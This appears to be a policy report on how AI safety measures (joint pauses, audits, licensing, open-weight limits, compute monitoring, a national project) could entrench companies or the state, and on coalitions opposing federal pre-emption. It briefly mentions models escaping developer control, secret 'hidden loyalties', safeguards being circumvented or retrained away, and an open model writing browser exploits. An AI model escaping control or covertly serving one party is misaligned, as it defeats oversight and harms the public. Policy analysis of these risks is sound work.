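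Finding a trusted verifier is also difficult. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A verifier that depends on the companies it inspects would be a poor safeguard against unsafe models or a disguised cartel. The blogger thezvi also reports, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that developers have given evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

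### Clearance letters

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026, then four weeks later withdrew its 1987 letter to the shareholder-advice firm ISS (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter therefore gives limited assurance, and it does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. Letters are more useful for joint testing than for a joint pause.

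General guidance has similar limits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the FTC are rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In 2024 they withdrew the last version, which dates from 2000. The agencies could use the new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pause triggered by test results under the rule of reason. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

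Whoever clears safety agreements also gains influence over the companies that make them. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* notes that Woodward took over the division without a formal announcement or consultation with the Senate. If a president's appointee can approve or cancel a safety agreement at will, the president could trade approval for private favours, such as control over a company's models. Publishing the clearance letters and the reasons for them would make such a trade harder to hide.

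### Agreements under government supervision

American law already has a stronger model in the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. One provision lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, which the Act defines broadly. Officials oversee the meetings and keep records, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement can use it as a defence in antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic.

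Lawyers could dispute whether slowing AI counts as national defence. The greater danger is an alliance between a president and the leading developers, which nonplus estimates is one of the two largest routes to extreme concentration of power. If only the executive branch supervises an agreement, that alliance could grow stronger. An agreement should therefore expire automatically, admit smaller developers and give Congress and an independent monitor its full records. It should cover only tests and pauses, so that companies do not use the meetings to discuss prices or customers.

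The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that developers claiming an antitrust safe harbour should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would compensate the public for reduced competition at the frontier and help smaller firms. It would also create a safety risk, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model if the evaluators missed something.

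### Mandatory rules instead of private pacts

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, but the least likely to come soon. If Congress required every developer to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring. A statute would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact, and anyone could read its terms. Competitors could lobby for it together without losing legal protection.

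Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, but it would not set a common pace. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require tests, safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or badly hurting over 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that smaller dangers and other harms, such as fraud, would not count.

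Stopping one dangerous model after tests does not by itself give every developer time to prepare for the next one. Amodei's November essay goes further than the draft bill as Baker Botts describes it. He calls for speed limits to prevent fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without people, and for legislation on the pace of frontier development. An American statute would not bind Chinese developers in China, so slowing them too would take an agreement between governments, which is a matter for diplomacy rather than antitrust law.

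## Would controls on dangerous AI strengthen the largest companies or the state?

A law that makes every developer stop at the same point avoids the cartel problem, but someone has to decide which models are too dangerous and catch developers who cheat. Two days after Amodei's September essay, Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance and weapons, published the statement *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The group's director, Evan Greer, doesn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves but thinks lawmakers should believe them about the danger. She calls unregulated AI an "existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". She wants strict rules that neither undermine open-source models nor entrench the largest companies.

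She doesn't discuss particular rules in her statement. Governments could license or audit developers, limit the publication of model weights, monitor who uses large amounts of computing power, or merge frontier development into one government project. Each would guard against a different danger and give power to different people.

### The fight over SB 1047

In early 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill that touched on most of these ideas. Developers of the largest models would have to assess whether their models could cause catastrophic harm and be able to shut them down. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would compete with private ones.

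EFF (2024) offered to support the bill if Wiener cut it down to CalCompute. The bill did not define phrases such as "unsafe behavior", and EFF feared only the richest companies could afford to work out what they meant. It also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety predictions proved wrong. It borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which a phishing email is an ordinary email that sends the reader to a malicious webpage. A model that never sees the webpage can avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

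In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face warned in a joint letter that the bill would harm the open-source community (Mozilla, 2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google also wrote long letters to lawmakers, and that the industry said the bill endangered open source and start-ups. Meta had its own reason to worry because it published the weights of its Llama models.

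Wiener changed the bill in response. According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), developers would have to shut down only models they still possessed, and would not be responsible for an open model that someone else had turned into an effectively different one. He also dropped a proposal to create a regulator. Other amendments removed the criminal penalties and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

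The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Covington & Burling quotes him as saying that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Earlier that month he had worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) calls the veto a massive giveaway to Big Tech. Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, regretted losing both the safety rules and CalCompute.

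Critics of the largest technology companies therefore disagreed about whether the bill would help those companies. The companies opposed it, which suggests it would not have helped them, but a law that burdens large companies can burden their small rivals more. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

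### Who pays for compliance?

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits. The audits guard against a developer publishing a safety plan and then ignoring it. They could also help the largest companies if their rivals can't afford the audits.

There is evidence that rules can strengthen the largest companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg report that a sample of more than 27,000 websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became more concentrated. Evidence about AI rules is thinner. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026), an opinion piece,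 says the EU itself reported an economic burden on start-ups under the AI Act. It also cites the think tank Bruegel's argument that Europe's research problems began decades before its digital rules.

The data protection law and the AI Act both apply to small firms, but the state laws mostly don't. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but impose their heavier duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As more models cross the threshold, the revenue limit will matter more. While it stays in place, these laws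 give little support to the claim that safety rules entrench the largest companies.

More demanding audits could change that. An audit that cost $2 million would take 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a company at the Illinois limit, but 0.004 per cent for a company that earned $50 billion. Anthropic's voluntary contract with Accenture is worth about $200 million a year, and a company at the limit would have to spend about 40 per cent of its revenue to buy the same service. Lawmakers could avoid this by having the state choose the auditors and charge developers in proportion to their revenue. This would also stop developers from picking lenient auditors.

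The revenue limit also leaves a safety gap. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would escape the audit, even though it could more easily hide what its models could do because it had no customers. Adding a test based on training costs, like the one in SB 1047, would close the gap without affecting small developers.

Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the law's supporters. It is at least as likely that they backed it because complying would cost them little as because it would help them against competitors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, at most 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that needs an audit.

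### Who may stop a release?

Licensing is meant to prevent the release of AI models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack infrastructure, or that could escape their developer's control. It mostly strengthens the officials who grant the licences, because they can block a release, whereas an auditor can only report a problem.

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an early example of government controls on AI models. In June 2026, President Trump first asked developers to submit their best models for voluntary review. About two weeks later, his administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Officials initially said they would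 allow a new release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. The government lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the right to reconsider.

An official who sets a standard that nobody can meet can approve or refuse whatever they like. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. That month, a presidential memorandum told agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit the government's lawful use of their tools. This shows why a company might drop its limits on surveillance to get its next model approved, though it doesn't prove that the export controls were a punishment. Writing for EFF in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional.

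Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee on EFF's behalf that companies must be free to release new models without government permission. But the June controls required no licensing law, so the lack of one does not stop officials from intervening. A statute could even reduce their power if it closed the other routes to control.

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to suspend a model to a federal judge. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it bars every other department and official from suspending one. The House FRONTIER Act would instead let the government halt dangerous models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to give the government a similar power and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

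A judge is a better safeguard than a supposedly independent agency. In June, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the FTC at will, so he could probably control a licensing agency too. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Those protections could resemble the ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to approve a film or go to court promptly, and had to prove his case there. Under a similar rule, officials could not block a model by failing to reply.

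State laws are another check, because the president does not appoint the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois. A House draft from June would suspend state rules on model development for three years, and the Senate and Anthropic drafts would also override some state laws. A single set of rules would save companies money but leave enforcement in fewer hands. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, that it is still unclear what they will do about AI, and that states may act sooner.

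### Open weights

Limits on open weights are meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, and users can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an example from October 2026. Mozilla had published the code for some security fixes to its Firefox browser but had not yet sent users the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used those fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

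The June export controls illustrate the case for open models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere because people could use them only through its service. Legion LegalTech sued the government because its developers in Canada had lost access. If Legion had downloaded an open model, nobody could have taken it away. A ruler would similarly find it hard to take away models that his opponents had already downloaded. This permanence is both the main benefit and the main danger of open weights. Independent researchers can also examine published weights for signs of hidden loyalties.

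Open models are a useful check on concentration of power only if they are nearly as good as closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by about three months. Since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show, which could put it closer to eight months. It adds that faulty hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests.

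Open models lag closed ones by four to eight months, so if a closed model turns out to be good at writing attacks, software companies have about that long to fix their products before an open model can do the same. Governments could therefore delay the publication of weights until defences are ready, without banning it. Each delay should be based on independent tests for a few severe dangers, and it should expire unless officials can show that the danger remains.

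At today's pace of progress, open models also limit what a leading company can do with its advantage. That protection would weaken if AI began to automate AI research. In the rapid acceleration Davidson describes, open models would be furthest behind when people most needed an alternative.

A permanent US ban on new open models would mainly strengthen American companies that sell closed models and foreign developers that publish theirs. The Manhattan Institute says that Chinese models are already the world's default choice for open weights. Several companies can host the same open model, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. American users who lost access to new open models would have to pay a closed developer or choose a Chinese model. Independent testers have found the Chinese models much easier to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards. The Star's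 *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill advancing in Congress that would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### Monitoring large computing use

A licence would not stop a developer that secretly trained a dangerous model on rented chips. Requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities and report very large training runs could expose it. These rules would give more power to the government, which could demand the records. They could also help the largest cloud companies, which develop AI themselves and would learn what their rivals were training. EFF objected to the version in SB 1047 because cloud companies would have to keep records for seven years and be able to shut a model down. The bill did not make clear when the police could demand the records or a shutdown.

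The threshold determines how many people such checks affect. At the chip speed and usage that Davidson and colleagues assume, 10²⁶ operations take about 35 million hours on a single H100. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that run costs about $70 million, so the checks would affect only a few very large customers. But the computing needed for an equally capable model falls to a third each year, so a government would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover such models, as with the EU's threshold.

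| Years from now | Operations for the same performance | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $69 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.6 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | $290,000 |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²² | $32,000 |

If the trend continues and rental prices stay the same, as the table assumes, the checks would reach university departments and small firms after seven years. An early version of SB 1047 would have had a similar effect, because it also covered any model that could match the performance of one above the threshold. The rights groups are therefore right to worry that monitoring would spread, even if it started with a handful of companies.

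The law could require cloud companies to report only the customer's identity and the amount of computing used, not the data or code. It could also require police to get a warrant for anything more, and companies to delete the records after a year. Only the legislature should be able to lower the reporting threshold.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Lowering the threshold indefinitely would eventually mean watching almost everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the most extreme form of this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial and some have done harm, but humanity has not yet drawn a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not remove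 those materials from every home, and cities would be destroyed.

Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Three features of today's world leave it exposed. States can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

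Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to that last group. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That would be a good objection if a catastrophe required a large organisation, but a few people would be enough if each could destroy a city.

To stop every attack, a state would have to detect anyone who began preparing one. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer. He estimates that, at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

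He also imagines that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, even that ratio requires a system that wrongly jails at most one innocent person in 10,000. With an error rate of one in 1,000, it would jail a thousand innocent people for each plotter.

Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It gives a reason for surveillance, whose strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, but leaves open whether the world should build this system. He warns that the same tools could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. Even a system that a government built but left switched off would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".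 If a world government fell under the control of a harmful ideology, political progress might end permanently, which is close to the lasting takeover that MacAskill fears.

Bostrom proposes designing the system so that several independent parties must agree before it operates and officials see only the information they need. This would work while those parties remained independent, but a ruler seeking permanent control would try to capture them first. Bostrom adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. The secret wiretapping after September 2001 supports his concern about crises, but does not show that an earlier system would have prevented it.

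Guariglia's testimony offers a civil-liberties answer to Bostrom, whom he does not mention. He says that many protections used to depend on the high cost of surveillance. A cheap system that watches everyone would immediately remove those protections from innocent people to stop a danger that may never arise. He would instead make society harder to attack by having governments report the software flaws they find, install updates quickly and replace old code prone to common errors, which he says account for at least 65 per cent of software vulnerabilities.

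This is a strong answer for cyberattacks. The Firefox attacks worked because users had not yet received an update, so faster updates would have protected them without anyone watching the attackers. It is weaker for biological weapons, because protecting people's bodies takes longer than updating their software. Bostrom suggests defences that don't require mass surveillance, such as better air filters and early detection of outbreaks. He also suggests checks on customers who buy dangerous biological supplies and on staff in certain laboratories. These checks would cover a small number of people whose work gives them unusual access, and would do much less damage than mass surveillance if a government later abused them.

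### A single government project

Merging the leading developers into one government project is meant to end the race between them, make their models harder to steal and stop a chief executive from taking control. It would also increase the head of government's power more than any of the other controls would, and Forethought advises against it unless other risks make it necessary.

Bostrom's account of the Manhattan Project gives two more reasons for caution. Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany was defeated. Some later campaigned for international control of nuclear energy, but by then the government made the decisions and they had little influence. AI engineers who joined a national project out of fear of China could end up in the same position. The project's secrecy also didn't last. The Soviet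 Union tested its own bomb four years after the war, and Bostrom thinks that without its spies it would have needed no more than another year or two.

A legislature could require the project to share its models with the courts, the opposition and several independent testers, and could set a date for its funding to end. But these safeguards would be weakest against the head of government, whom they are meant to restrain. The project would employ the people who understood the technology, and the head of government would control their jobs, their security clearances and the information that reached the legislature.

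Governments could also gain control gradually through ownership. In June 2026 Sam Altman discussed giving the American government a stake in OpenAI, so that citizens could share the profits from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders plans a one-time 50 per cent tax on the leading AI companies, payable in shares that would give the government votes and board seats. Either plan could spread wealth more widely. But under Sanders's plan, a president who chose the board members would gain influence inside every leading developer. Non-voting shares would distribute the same profits without giving the president that influence.

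## Which measures do both sides support, and where have they worked together?

Both camps would prefer that several institutions be able to check the state and the developers, and neither would want a president to choose directors for every leading AI company. In the United States, both have also campaigned against pre-emption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject.

### Five shared measures

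Both camps ask for some version of each measure in the table. The last column describes American law because the joint campaigns took place in the United States.

| Measure | Rights groups' reason | Catastrophic-risk thinkers' reason | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on government use of AI | Stop warrantless profiling | Stop a leader using AI to find and crush opponents | Congress has not closed the data-purchase gap |
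| Open procurement terms | Show what agencies buy and for what | Show whose orders military AI must follow | Pentagon policy demands "any lawful use" |
| Whistleblower protection | Expose secret programmes | Expose hidden loyalties and dangerous models | California protects some developers' staff; a federal bill is pending |
| Outside audits | Find errors and bias | Find dangerous abilities and hidden aims | Illinois has passed a requirement; a federal bill is pending |
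| Inspection by legislatures and courts | Let people contest decisions | Keep the executive from being the only one that understands the systems | Congress can issue subpoenas; most people can't get a secret programme into court |

The camps disagree about what each measure should cover. Rights groups want to restrict even surveillance that officials consider lawful. Davidson and colleagues mainly want government AI to follow the law and no single person to control it. An agency that bought every protester's location data could meet Davidson and colleagues' conditions and still alarm the ACLU.

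Published contracts would help a rights lawyer more than someone worried about a coup, because a contract may not specify whose orders a model obeys. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want developers to publish their model specs. Federal policy has discouraged even negotiated limits since the president's June 2026 memorandum on suppliers.

The two camps have signed a joint letter on whistleblowers. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) was sent to congressional leaders by ten organisations that support whistleblowers and fight fraud. Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it. The signers mention chatbots that harm children as well as loss of control and "power grabs". They praise California's SB 53 because it protects employees who report a catastrophic risk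 even when their company has broken no law.

SB 53 protects AI company employees who report a danger only if it involves mass casualties or enormous financial damage. That provision would not protect an engineer who revealed that her company was helping police compile lists of protesters. An engineer who found a secret loyalty in an AI model might have to argue that it could cause harm on that scale.

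The signers want Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but not in exchange for pre-emption. The law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law in its June tracker of federal AI bills, which deals with non-consensual sexual images.

### What a federal audit would look for

Large AI developers and safety advocates both support audits, so the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo thinks Congress could move quickly on them, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety rules, wants enforceable standards because, it argues, all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years.

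The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the outside checks that the House FRONTIER Act would require. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual independent audit. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier, who could see its unredacted records at any time. The low revenue threshold would narrow the gap that state laws leave for laboratories that spend heavily but sell little.

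The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The model must also help someone with a weapon, commit certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Mass surveillance doesn't qualify. A model that secretly obeyed its developer's chief executive might not qualify either, since the person who runs the company would still control it. A quick coup might also kill fewer than 50 people. The bill therefore addresses AI takeover much better than it addresses either camp's fears about people in power.

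According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an earlier draft of the bill would have protected auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. That might attract auditors, but it would leave victims with one fewer party to sue.

The FRONTIER Act would give state attorneys general the audit reports on request and the public a redacted version. Rights groups would want a court to be able to examine the system itself, which the judges in the SyRI case could not do. Congress already has wider powers, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate both AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools.

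### The campaign to protect state laws

In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, and more than 140 other organisations protested in a letter (Demand Progress, *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

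Supporters of pre-emption then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. The table shows who signed the main letters against it. Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI campaign on the dangers of advanced AI.

| Letter | Rights and accountability signers | Catastrophic-risk signers | Not among the signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025, on the defence bill | Access Now, AI Now, Brennan Center, CDT, Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Fight for the Future, Mozilla | Encode AI, Alliance for Secure AI | ACLU, EFF, FLI, ARI |
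| 2 December 2025, on whistleblowers | Government Accountability Project, Transparency International U.S. | Kokotajlo, Hilton and Russell, as individuals | ACLU, EFF, CDT, EPIC, FLI |
| 21 May 2026, to Representative Lori Trahan | Demand Progress, Oakland Privacy, Public Citizen | Encode AI, FLI | ACLU, EFF, CDT, EPIC |

The first list comes from Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter with more than 250 signers. Demand Progress collected the signatures, so the signers may not have planned anything together. EFF acted in parallel by sending Congress its own letter against pre-emption.

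The May letter is better evidence of coordination, because in it the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and its co-signers describe themselves as a coalition that had worked for a year to block pre-emption. FLI and Encode AI belonged to the coalition, but the largest digital-rights groups did not sign the letter.

Opposition to a federal ban also reached far beyond the two camps. Teachers, musicians and parents' groups signed the November letter, and the National Association of Attorneys General lists 36 attorneys general who opposed a ban, from states as different as Utah and New York. The 99 to 1 vote therefore can't be credited to an alliance between rights groups and catastrophic-risk thinkers.

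Congress left pre-emption out of the defence bill, and President Trump acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC answered each step by arguing that neither the president nor an agency has the authority to cancel state law.

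Even if EPIC is right about that, states could still retreat. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause.

Utah is a clearer case of federal pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Republican bill that would have required safety plans and let whistleblowers sue. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate after the White House told a Senate leader that it was "unfixable". Demand Progress (2026) similarly argues that a federal ban could succeed without winning in court if states feared the cost of defending their laws.

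### How a compromise divided the opponents

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had helped defeat the 2025 ban. On 4 June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft that combined federal safety rules with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes a backlash among progressives in her state. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A group of 203 state legislators also wrote to oppose the freeze.

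The sponsors narrowed the ban in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would leave privacy, consumer and child-safety laws in force. Rights groups therefore had less to lose, but safety groups had to decide whether to give up the laws in California, New York and Illinois in exchange for one federal law.

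The opponents split, but not by camp. *ICYMI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group focused on technology policy, opposed the June draft and backed the new bill. In *What They're Saying*, from the same office, Encode AI calls the bill "a step in the right direction", and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it the best AI safety bill anyone has introduced. Both said it still had problems, and a sponsor's office is likely to choose the friendlier remarks for a press release.

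ARI shares Encode AI's concerns about advanced AI but was more critical of the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that the bill would override state rules immediately, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to set up. The bill would never restore the states' powers, and it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. It also lets developers decide whether a risky model's benefits justify its release, although the government could step in later.

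On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She may have to proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the change, according to Lau and colleagues. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, EPIC's president, Alan Butler, said Congress should match the strongest protections that states have adopted. Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter if, say, a state demanded more frequent audits but the federal verifier had better access.

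Companies also complain, reasonably, about conflicting state rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same audience that some laws require online services to check users' ages while others restrict the data needed to do it. He thinks such conflicts cost small businesses most. His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

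### Why it is easier to oppose a bill together

Each member of a coalition can oppose a bill for its own reasons. The November 2025 letter is mostly about discrimination, children and health care, with a brief mention of cyberattacks and biological weapons near the end. Encode AI could sign it without asking the others to put catastrophic risk first. To propose a law together, the members would have to agree on which dangers it covers.

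In October 2025 FLI published a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. Its best-known signers included Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. They signed as individuals, so the statement did not commit organisations like the ACLU or EFF to a position. A year later, Fight for the Future raised a similar concern in its own statement, while continuing to distrust AI companies.

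Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill in September 2026, according to Common Dreams. The bill would also pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that superintelligence is not coming. "The risk isn't the software," she wrote. "It's the technofascists." Someone who agrees with her would see such a ban as wasted effort.

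Similar arguments about which risks deserve attention go back to FLI's 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and her three co-authors on a well-known paper about language models replied that the letter focused on imaginary future risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing. Her institute and Encode AI nevertheless both signed the November 2025 letter defending state laws, which they could do without changing their views on superintelligence.

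Distrust of industry helps the camps oppose pre-emption but makes it harder for them to agree on a replacement. The coalition that wrote to Trahan warned her about Leading the Future, a political fund with backers from OpenAI, Palantir and the investor Andreessen Horowitz. A safety group may welcome OpenAI's support for an audit law because it makes the law more likely to pass, while a rights group may take that support as a sign that the law is weak. Critics also distrust some safety organisations because of their financial and personal links to people at Anthropic.

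The hardest disagreement is over who should enforce the rules. EFF opposes licensing and condemned the June export controls. The Institute for Law & AI also criticises the government for using powers not designed for frontier AI to improvise against a developer, but concludes that Congress should pass a law soon.

The FRONTIER Act offers a possible compromise. The commerce secretary could halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

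These limits protect developers from officials who act arbitrarily better than the June controls did. They do less for the people rights groups represent, because the bill excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A commerce secretary could stop a company's dangerous model, but the bill would not stop an immigration agency from using a safe model to list protesters.
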